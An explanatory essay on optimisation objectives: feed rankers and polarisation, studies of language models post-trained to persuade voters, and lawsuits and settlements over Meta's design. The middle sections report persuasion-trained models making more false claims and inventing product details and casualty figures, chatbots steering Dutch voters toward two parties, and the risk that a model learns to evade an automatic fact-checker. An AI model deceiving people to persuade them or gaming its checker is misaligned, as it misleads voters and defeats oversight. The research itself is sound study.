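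Other ways of reducing partisan hostility have a larger effect on each person than changing a feed's ranking. According to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, they shift people by 5.4 degrees on average. Most were single sessions, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that the sessions could reach millions of people. A company, by contrast, can apply a new ranking to all its users and leave it running.

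The benefit may not keep growing. Industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured its full effect. If they are right, the gap would narrow once, by 1.5 degrees, and then go on widening at its usual rate.

The value of the drop also depends on what it leads to. The experiment found no change in support for partisan violence or in empathy for the other side. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some political scientists find little connection between affective polarisation and support for undemocratic behaviour. Less hostility is worth something by itself, but a company or regulator shouldn't count on it to make democracy safer.

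A small benefit to the public is worth having if it has almost no drawbacks, and on this evidence the ranker that penalised toxic posts is the strongest candidate. It reduced polarisation, did not noticeably worsen people's experiences and increased time on X. Facebook would have more reason than X to refuse it. The evidence is too weak to justify a law requiring any of the five.

### What volunteers on desktop computers cannot show

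Browser extensions do not change feeds in phone apps, where most people use social media. In Stray's experiment, participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the monitored browser, while just over half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total. Most of their scrolling therefore took place in feeds the researchers had not changed. Changing all their feeds might have a larger effect, but these results are not enough to estimate how much larger.

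The volunteers were also unusual. Over 250,000 people started the screening survey, about 17,000 installed the extension, and nearly half of those removed it within a week. The team spent more than $400,000 on recruitment. The last survey, in January 2025, drew 3,739 responses, and only 53% of the final sample answered any survey after the first. Dropouts were no more common with the new feeds than in the control group, so dropout probably did not create the effect. But people willing to let researchers edit their feeds for $10 may react differently from other users.

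The biggest gap in these experiments is the effect on people who write posts, which companies' own A/B tests also miss. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that these people learn from ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes what everyone can read. The Polish parties changed what they posted, but a few thousand volunteers are too few to make a politician do so. If a platform changed the ranking for everybody, creators might also learn to fake the qualities that a classifier rewards, for example by adding a touching personal story to an attack.

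*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent researchers can alter the recommendation system itself on Bluesky, an open network, which lets them get closer to a real change of ranking. In the Bluesky experiment during the 2024 election, limiting the influence of a few extreme users reduced the toxic content people saw and left their experience of the platform about as good, according to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research (2026). Northwestern University reports only modest effects on how individuals engaged over the two months, and notes that Bluesky's users lean left. Bluesky also carries too small a share of political debate to give most politicians a reason to change what they post.

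### The trial that only a platform could run

A platform could change the ranking for everyone in a community, including the people who post, on both phones and computers. Facebook, for example, could randomly choose half of 200 towns and cities and, for at least a year, give every user there the ranker that penalised toxic posts. Local newspapers and candidates for mayor would then lose reach if they posted insults, because most of their readers would have that kind of feed. Researchers could compare how often local politicians attacked their opponents in the two groups of towns. National politicians would still write for the whole country, so the trial would miss part of the effect.

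An independent polling company would survey 500 adults in each town, including people without a Facebook account. If 0.2% of the variation in polarisation lies between towns, the 100,000 answers are worth about 50,000 independent ones:

100,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.002) ≈ 50,000

By the rule of thumb used for the Bradford trial, 25,000 people in each group are enough to detect a difference of about 0.025 standard deviations, close to the difference Stray's team found with its volunteers. Facebook would also record advertising revenue in each town and how many people were still using the service at the end.

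The company would need to keep the rest of its ranking unchanged for the year. X changed its ranking in July 2026 to show less provocative content, and *Je to oficiální*, an article in the Czech newspaper Lidovky.cz, points out that a company can just as easily reverse such a change. After the year, half the towns with the new ranking would return to the old one, which would show whether politicians went back to their old habits and whether any fall in hostility lasted.

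Facebook should also say in advance how much revenue it would give up to reduce polarisation by a given amount, because in 2020 Zuckerberg would not accept any material drop in its main engagement metric.

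## What happens to accuracy when an AI is trained to persuade

Changing a feed's objective changes which of other people's posts users see. A chatbot writes its own messages, so its objective can also affect whether they are true. If the Reyes campaign trained its chatbot only to move voters towards Reyes, the training would not reward accuracy, although it would not instruct the chatbot to lie. Researchers have tested how this kind of training affects a model's claims, using both paid volunteers and simulated voters.

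### How the largest study worked

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them of it, then rated their agreement again. The 707 positions were politically balanced. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, in points. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

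The researchers then used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 factual claims the models had made in more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the AI's at 0.84. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the AI's ratings may be less reliable for claims by other models.

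A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The worry that the effect of a message tuned on quick surveys will fade before polling day is therefore partly right, but a good deal of the effect lasts.

### Training with a persuasion reward model

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

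The other method used a reward model and left the chatbot itself unchanged. The team had 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade somebody, with that person's ratings before and after. They used these to train a second copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would move. When a new participant sent a message, the chatbot drafted several replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the study, reports 12 drafts per message in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

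This method works better when the drafts differ more in how persuasive they are. If their effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 drafts will beat the average draft by about 1.6 points. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, the gain is about 0.3 points.

On two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3. On commercial models it added only 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8, and the researchers suspect that these models' drafts were too similar for the reward model to have much choice. Imitation added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

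Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, though most gains were smaller. The 51% figure probably refers to the smaller Llama model, whose effect rose from about 6 points to 9 according to the preprint. Post-training made this model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign whose plans break OpenAI's rules could therefore get similar results from a model that OpenAI does not control.

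A company's general post-training can increase a model's persuasiveness even more than training aimed at persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points. They could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions.

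### Persuading with facts

Each model also received one of eight instructions on how to argue. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views at length before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the basic instruction. The study's summary reports this as a 27% gain. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

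The Reyes chatbot's story about taking the bus with her grandmother would therefore probably have persuaded Dana less than many figures about bus routes. Knowing about her mother would not have helped the chatbot much either. When the researchers gave models personal details such as a participant's starting opinion, age and politics, the effect grew by only 0.43 points on a base of 8.5. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion much better. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions.

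But the reward model seems to have increased persuasion in other ways too. It raised the number of claims in the Llama models' conversations by only 1.15. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32-point gain. The rest must come from which facts the replies used, how they presented them, or some quality that nobody measured.

### The cost in accuracy

Across all models, 81% of claims counted as accurate. Most of the methods that made models more persuasive lowered that share:

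| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use facts | +2.29 on average, compared with the basic instruction | −16 for GPT-4o (March 2025), −10 and −14 for GPT-4.5 |

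When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Newer commercial models were not reliably more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points worse than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

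The researchers also estimated what a campaign could achieve by using every method at once. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among those who started out opposed. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, but also almost sixteen accurate ones instead of fewer than five.

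A persuasive chatbot may teach people more true things than a less persuasive one, which makes it hard to separate persuasion from education. But all its true claims support one side, three in ten of its claims are false, and the listener can't tell which ones.

### Whether false claims persuade

A campaign that removes false claims will lose votes if those claims persuade better than true ones, but it may lose few if they are a by-product of training.

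The evidence favours the second explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of the larger Llama model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and it became 0.7 points less persuasive, a drop that could be due to chance. Across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The test with made-up information is weak, however, because the instruction added only half a false claim to a conversation with 20 claims.

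David Rand, a senior author of the study, thinks that models run short of good facts. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes him as saying that if you need enough facts, "you eventually are going to run out of good ones". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, suggests the same explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*, but only as a possibility for future research to test.

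If Rand is right, how much persuasion a chatbot loses by being accurate depends on whether it can replace its false claims with true ones. When instructed to use facts, GPT-4o made about 25 claims, nine or ten of them inaccurate. At 0.3 points per claim, deleting those without replacing them would reduce persuasion by almost 3 points. Replacing them might not reduce it at all.

Other results in the study suggest that a model can become more persuasive and more accurate at once. Among the open-weight models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way, larger ones were better on both measures. Imitation also made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive, perhaps because many of the conversations they copied came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. If the effects of imitation and the reward model on accuracy add up, a Llama model with both would be about 2.6 points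 more persuasive than an untrained one and have a share of accurate claims about 2.7 percentage points higher.

### Chatbots for real candidates

Hackenburg's participants discussed issues, and people may hold their views of candidates more firmly. Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates before three national elections, in a study published in *Nature*. They told a chatbot to argue for one of the leading candidates while staying positive, respectful and fact-based, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

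*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where people probably had less settled views of the candidates, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Few of the American participants changed how they planned to vote, according to Science News, and the effect had weakened but not disappeared a month later.

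Here too, the chatbot persuaded people mainly with facts, and it became far less persuasive when Lin's team stopped it from using them. Most of its claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The team used an AI to check the claims and compared its judgements with those of professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, notes that right-leaning social media users also share more inaccurate information. In a commentary published with the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge.

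Lin and colleagues did not train their chatbot to persuade, and they told it to rely on facts, so the gap in accuracy between the parties came from the model itself. That gap would complicate any accuracy rule. Removing false claims from every campaign's chatbot would cut more material from right-wing campaigns, and they would have grounds to complain unless they trusted the checker.

### Training on simulated customers and voters

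Most campaigns could not afford 56,000 conversations with paid participants, but an AI audience is much cheaper. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model is trained on feedback from an AI audience. They used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

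For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions of a text. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each commented on both versions and picked one. El and Zou used two training methods. "Rejection fine-tuning" trained the model to write more like the version the majority preferred, and "text feedback" also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then tested it on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles and used GPT-4o to check the output for harmful content. They instructed the models to remain truthful.

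The table gives the percentage of outputs with each problem:

| Problem | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
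| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation highlighted in El and Zou's summary is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49 if the model wrote one for each article. Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9% under the same method, even though its posts also became more popular with the simulated audience. Even after training, Qwen produced less disinformation than Llama did, so choosing Qwen over Llama would have improved accuracy more than refusing to train Llama.

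Some of the summary's other figures pair results from different models or methods. For elections, it reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain comes from Llama with text feedback, which produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. The summary's figures for both harms come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4%. For sales, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, and the 14.0% rise in misleading claims comes from Llama with text feedback. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method.

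The term "vote share" also overstates what El and Zou measured. They count how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's statement to the untrained model's, and subtract 50%. A gain of 4.9% means that the audience preferred the trained model's statement about 55% of the time. Candidates in real elections don't compete against an untrained version of their own chatbot, so the figure can't be used to predict votes.

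The rise in election disinformation is small, so it needs careful interpretation. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's disinformation count rose from about 58 to 71 out of 1,024 statements, a difference that chance could produce. Election disinformation rose in both models under both methods, which makes a real effect more likely, but each model's two results share the same starting figure and so are not independent. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much too large to be chance, while the fall in Llama's is of borderline statistical significance.

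El and Zou had people validate the judgements of the AI that looked for harm, but they tested only the sales gain on real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Nobody has shown that the campaign statements would persuade real voters.

Their examples show how the drift happens. One product description did not say what a watch case was made of. The untrained model left the material out, the model trained with rejection fine-tuning praised the watch's "high-quality materials", and the model trained with text feedback said the case was silicone. In a news post about a bombing, "at least 78" deaths became 80. A writer who had learned that detail wins approval, and who didn't check the details, would make the same mistakes, much as Rand describes models filling a quota of facts. The populist statements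 are different, because "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" is an opinion that no fact-checker could mark false.

### Chatbots that teach

The same ability to produce facts on demand could help voters learn. In another study by Rand, Pennycook and colleagues, which Waldron also describes, people became less convinced of conspiracy theories after a chatbot argued against them, even if they thought the chatbot was a human expert. The chatbot was persuading people towards the truth, so persuading them also educated them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT similarly tries to talk people out of an economic misconception and into the view that most academic economists hold, with instructions not to invent evidence or deceive. As the title suggests, people are harder to persuade if they think the model is politically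 biased.

This works only when experts agree on the right answer, and in that study the researchers left ChatGPT to decide what economists agreed on. Expert agreement can't settle whether Dana should care more about buses or property tax.

Other researchers have tried to measure political learning directly. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) had people in the United States and India discuss issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment with a chatbot. Before and after the conversation, it tested their knowledge and asked how confident they felt. Measuring both knowledge and confidence is useful because a chatbot could make people more confident without teaching them anything. Scores can also rise because people have seen the questions before, so a study like this needs a control group that takes the quiz twice without the conversation.

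*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot built on a voting advice application, a tool that matches voters with parties. Users were very satisfied, and their median rating was 5 out of 7 when asked whether they understood the political landscape better. But the study relied on users' own reports and did not test what they had learned. People who used chatbots daily had about 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain than those who rarely or never did, and people with a positive attitude to AI also reported larger gains. Both groups may have learned more or simply liked the tool more.

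Hackenburg's results give a stronger reason to distrust people's own reports of how much they learned. Participants tended to report learning the most from the most persuasive methods. A developer who trained a chatbot to make voters feel informed might therefore get one that packs its replies with claims, many of them false. A chatbot meant to educate should instead be trained on how well users do on a quiz with checked answers, because training it on user satisfaction surveys would reward the same behaviour as training it to persuade.

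### The Dutch test of voting advice

A general-purpose chatbot can also steer voters when nobody has trained it to persuade. Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put the same two parties on top in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%.

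The far-right PVV received about 30% of the recommendations and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA about 25%. According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the authority concluded that the chatbots turned any preference for the right or the left into a recommendation for one of these two parties. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) describes how parties such as the Christian democratic CDA hardly ever appeared, even when their positions matched the voter's perfectly.

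A chatbot could give this advice without saying anything false about any party's policies. Its mistake is matching the voter to the wrong party, which the agreement formula would catch but a fact-checker would not. A voting aid gets the match right because it compares the user's answers with each party's recorded positions. The companies had trained their chatbots to give answers that people like, and a confident recommendation of a famous party may well be one. All four chatbots have probably changed since October 2025, so the percentages may be out of date, but a developer who wants a chatbot to inform voters still has to test whether it matches them to the right party, as well as whether its facts are correct.

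### What a false claim should cost

Suppose a campaign wants a persuasive chatbot but doesn't want it to mislead people too badly. It can subtract a penalty for false claims from the reward:

score = points of opinion moved − penalty × share of claims that are false

In an invented example, message X moves opinion 10 points, and 30% of its claims are false. Message Y moves opinion 8 points, and 10% of its claims are false. Message Z moves opinion 5 points and makes no false claims.

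| Penalty | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | X |
| 5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 5 | X |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 5 | X or Y |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Y |
| 40 | −2 | 4 | 5 | Z |

Y beats X once the penalty exceeds 10 points, because at 10 both score 7 (10 − 0.3 × 10 for X and 8 − 0.1 × 10 for Y). Above 30, Z beats Y. The chatbot can calculate the scores, but a person has to choose the penalty. No experiment can find the right one, because it sets how many points of persuasion to give up to avoid a false claim. A campaign that cares only about winning would set it just high enough to avoid getting caught making false claims.

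By the same calculation, a campaign would reject the reward model on the Llama models only if the penalty were above about 105, because the reward model gained 2.32 points and added 2.22 percentage points of inaccurate claims. The campaign would choose the August 2024 version of GPT-4o over the March 2025 version at any penalty above 28. With a penalty of 50, it would therefore use the reward model but not the newer GPT-4o.

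The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose X makes 20 claims, six of them false, and the penalty is 15 times the share of claims that are false. X scores 5.5 and Y scores 6.5, so the campaign sends Y. Now the chatbot pads X with ten true but trivial claims, such as the date of the election, which don't change its effect on voters. The share of false claims falls to 20% and X's score rises to 7, so the campaign sends X, and voters hear the same six false claims. Deducting half a point for each false claim would prevent this, because X would score 7 with or without the padding, and Y, with one false claim among its ten, would score 7.5.

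Neither version addresses the Reyes chatbot's failure to mention the bus cuts. According to Waldron, Rand himself points out that arguments built on accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out. A penalty's effect also depends on the checker, because a model trained hard against an automatic fact-checker may learn to make the kinds of false claim that the checker misses.

### An experiment on training the trade-off away

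Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy after training, and their reward model had no term for it. To find out whether a chatbot can be both persuasive and accurate, researchers would have to add that term and see how much persuasion it costs. They could randomly assign people to four versions of the same model:

- The ordinary model, with an instruction to persuade but no persuasion training.
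- The model with a reward model that predicts only the change in opinion.
- The same, minus half a point for each claim that a fact-checking system rates false.
- The version with the penalty, plus a searchable collection of facts that people have checked.

The last version would test Rand's explanation, since a model that can look up more true facts shouldn't run out of them. Each version would argue for left-wing positions with half of its participants and right-wing positions with the other half, to see whether the accuracy penalty is larger for one side.

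If people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their starting ratings, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 6,400 people per group, by the rule of thumb used for the Bradford trial. That makes 25,600 people in total, a third as many as Hackenburg's team recruited. Human fact-checkers would judge a random sample of claims without knowing which version had made them, so a model could not pass by fooling the automatic checker. Participants would rate the issue again a month later.

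Suppose the version with the checked facts comes within a point of the version trained only to persuade in how much it moves people, and makes no more false claims than the ordinary model. The false claims would then have been a by-product of training to persuade, and a campaign could remove them without losing votes. If the penalty alone reduced persuasion by 3 points and the checked facts recovered 2 of them, most of the loss would have come from a shortage of accurate material, which a campaign could fix by paying researchers to gather more. If the checked facts recovered nothing, accuracy would lose votes, and few campaigns would choose it voluntarily.

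Participants would also take a quiz, like the one about Reyes and Holt, that scores their knowledge of each side's facts separately, because a chatbot that stated only true facts, all favouring its sponsor, would pass every other test in the experiment.

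## Who has the power to set the objective

Companies and campaigns make nearly all the decisions about what these systems optimise for, such as how heavily to penalise a persuasive chatbot for a false claim or how much weight a feed gives to viewing time. In 2026, American courts, state attorneys general and the European Commission all tried to change how social media companies treat their users. The American measures mostly changed features around the feed, such as notifications and the hours when teenagers can use an app. The Commission went further and proposed changes to what TikTok's ranking system counts.

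### Why a New Mexico judge left the algorithms alone

After ruling that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, about three quarters of it for treatment. In March, a jury had already set $375 million in penalties because Meta broke the state's consumer protection law. The state wanted a 15-year programme, but he limited it to five years and reduced the sum because other platforms share responsibility.

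He had heard evidence that would have supported going further. According to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that developers set a recommendation algorithm's goal and that Meta could choose a different one. It could optimise for education, give well-being more weight, ask users more often what they value, or judge changes over longer periods. In a June 2023 presentation, Meta acknowledged that engagement terms had an especially strong influence on how content was ranked for teenagers.

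The judge still ordered no changes to the design of the algorithms. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational". A court can check whether Meta sends a notification at 11 p.m., but would struggle to check whether a feed gives enough weight to well-being. He compared Meta to a polluting factory and said granting the requests would be like putting the factory into receivership to cut its pollution. He also refused to appoint a monitor, who in that comparison would have decided which pollutants to measure, what level was acceptable and whether the factory should make something else.

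The state might have met this objection with a more precise request. The same order requires Meta to improve its detection rate for new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over the five years, measured against a baseline that it must report within 30 days. This sets a result and leaves the engineering to the company. The state could have asked for a similar test of ranking. For example, after a teenager rejects diet videos, Meta would have to reduce their share of her feed to the level seen by an account with no interest in them, and keep it there for a month. Researchers could check this with automated accounts like those that Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok.

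But the judge thought that changing the algorithms would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which can protect decisions about which speech to present. He therefore asked how closely each feature was tied to content. Autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations affect how people see posts, so he did not restrict them. Notifications often reach people who aren't using the app, and Meta adds like counts without changing the post, so he restricted both.

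The judge found that Section 230 did not protect Meta from having to pay, because the state's claim concerned the design of the platforms and not what users posted. Meta must therefore help pay for treating harm that its recommendations contributed to, but it may keep recommending posts in the same way. The two conclusions are in some tension, although charging a company for the effects of a design is different from dictating how it displays posts.

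His remaining reason was that Meta was the only company in court. Its rivals also use autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations, so banning them only at Meta could damage its business while teenagers moved elsewhere. He thought legislatures or government agencies should make rules on such features for the whole industry.

He did place one restriction on recommendations, barring Meta from suggesting a New Mexico teenager's account to an adult who has no connection to that teenager. This rule is outside the score, like X's filter for Brazilian electoral law. The system can still predict that the adult would follow the account, but Meta can't suggest it. The rule addresses the clearest harm in the case, but it doesn't help a girl whose feed fills up with diet videos.

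For her, the order relies mainly on education. Every day for their first 30 days, new teenage users must see an information screen about topics such as rabbit holes and how to reset their recommendations. Few teenagers have used Meta's existing time tools, so this is probably the weakest part of the order.

### Damages in Los Angeles

Juries can make companies pay for the effects of a ranking formula, though they can't rewrite it. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old named Kaley, said her use of Instagram and YouTube from a young age had become addictive and contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages,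 and held Meta 70% responsible. Los Angeles Times' *Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit* (2026) reports that the companies' lawyers blamed her home life and the pandemic. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

Meta's share is $4.2 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size, but it faces thousands of similar claims. If 3,000 people each won the same amount, Meta would owe $12.6 billion. A Delaware court has ruled that its insurers do not have to cover such lawsuits.

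The prospect of damages works like a penalty in a company's objective. A design that harms more people will probably cost more, and the company decides how to reduce the harm, so no judge has to choose a weight. But the penalty is crude, because engineers can't tell from a verdict on the whole design how much of the harm came from the weight on viewing time and how much from autoplay or late-night notifications. It also comes late. Kaley, who said she was hooked in grade school, sued in 2023 and won in 2026.

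A second trial in Los Angeles might have shown whether another jury would agree. Two teenagers claimed that Snapchat's addictive design had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on 2 November that the company had settled with both. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that jury selection was still under way, so there was no verdict. Snap and TikTok had also settled with Kaley before her trial. Each settlement spared the company a possible defeat and left other companies with one fewer ruling to learn from.

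### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta made its largest settlement on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California. Twenty-nine states had accused it of designing its platforms to hook young users, and Meta had warned that losing could cost more than $1 trillion in penalties. It settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing.

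Reports of the deal give different totals. The District of Columbia's attorney general puts the total at $17.1 billion, with $12.1 billion guaranteed and $5 billion that depends on Meta's rivals (Fortune, 2026). Meta puts it at about $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion is conditional, according to The Next Web's *Meta is holding back $5.3bn*. The larger total appears to include a separate $1 billion deal with Texas.

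The table compares the settlement with the New Mexico order. It draws on *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) and The Standard's *Meta, US states agree $18 bn settlement in landmark teen safety case*.

| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | Settlement with 51 attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day by default, not counting messages or long videos |
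| Night | No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., with some exceptions | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default, and no overnight notifications |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden by default |
| Ranking | Algorithms unchanged, except that Meta may not recommend teenagers to unconnected adults | Personalised by default, with the option of a chronological feed |
| Length | Five years | Ten years |
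| Checks | Meta reports to the court twice a year | An independent auditor reports to the states |

Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, a cut of at least 110 minutes for the heaviest 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users, who spend 290 minutes a day or more. But a teenager who spends 50 minutes a day on Instagram is well below the limit in either column, so the incentive to use ranking to turn her 50 minutes into 60 is unchanged. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) observe in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal leaves Meta's core recommendation business largely intact.

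Teenagers can reject that objective by choosing a chronological feed, but only if they change a setting, which few people do. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law organisation, criticised the settlement for relying on parental controls and leaving the default algorithms in place.

### Paying to bind rivals

The conditional money addresses the problem of acting alone, which helped persuade both the New Mexico judge and many companies to leave ranking as it was. If Meta's rivals accept equivalent restrictions and pay comparable sums, Meta will owe the states the remaining money, its overnight block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and its daily allowance will fall to 60 minutes per app and two hours in total. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, named the rivals as TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, while Meta's announcement mentions only TikTok and YouTube.

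Suppose two platforms each earn $10 million a year from a state's teenagers. If both adopt a one-hour limit, each earns $8 million. If only one does, some of its users move to the other, so it earns $5 million and its rival earns $12 million. The limit therefore costs a company $2 million a year if its rival also has one and $5 million if its rival does not. A company that expects to face a limit anyway would pay up to $3 million a year to make sure its rival has one too.

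Meta has done something similar. It accepted a moderate limit immediately, agreed to a stricter one only if its rivals do the same, and gave the states a financial reason to pursue those rivals. Each attorney general would receive about $98 million more on average, based on figures in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026). The rivals have less reason to agree, since they would have to pay and would not gain any teenagers who might otherwise have moved to them from Meta. The states have to persuade them with the threat of lawsuits.

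A month after Meta's settlement, TikTok made its own deal with Alabama, paying $116.2 million at once and promising $183.8 million more if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller finds TikTok's product changes weaker than Meta's, and a dispute may follow over whether the terms count as equivalent. If the states accept weaker terms, they could collect Meta's conditional payment without getting the protection it was meant to secure.

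Keller could find no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. She also objects that the users affected, including children, had no chance to challenge terms that officials and companies had agreed in private. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that some critics call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation". C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, defends the industry-wide approach by arguing that teenagers move easily between dozens of apps. They do, but that does not make Meta's restrictions the best ones for every company. A state that later preferred another approach would have a financial reason to stick with Meta's.

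A similar clause could cover the objective itself, with Meta promising to stop ranking teenagers' feeds by predicted viewing time once TikTok and YouTube did the same. The settlement contains no such promise, so the companies' shared limits would cap how long teenagers scroll, but each company could still compete to keep them scrolling until the limit.

### What the European Commission wants TikTok to change

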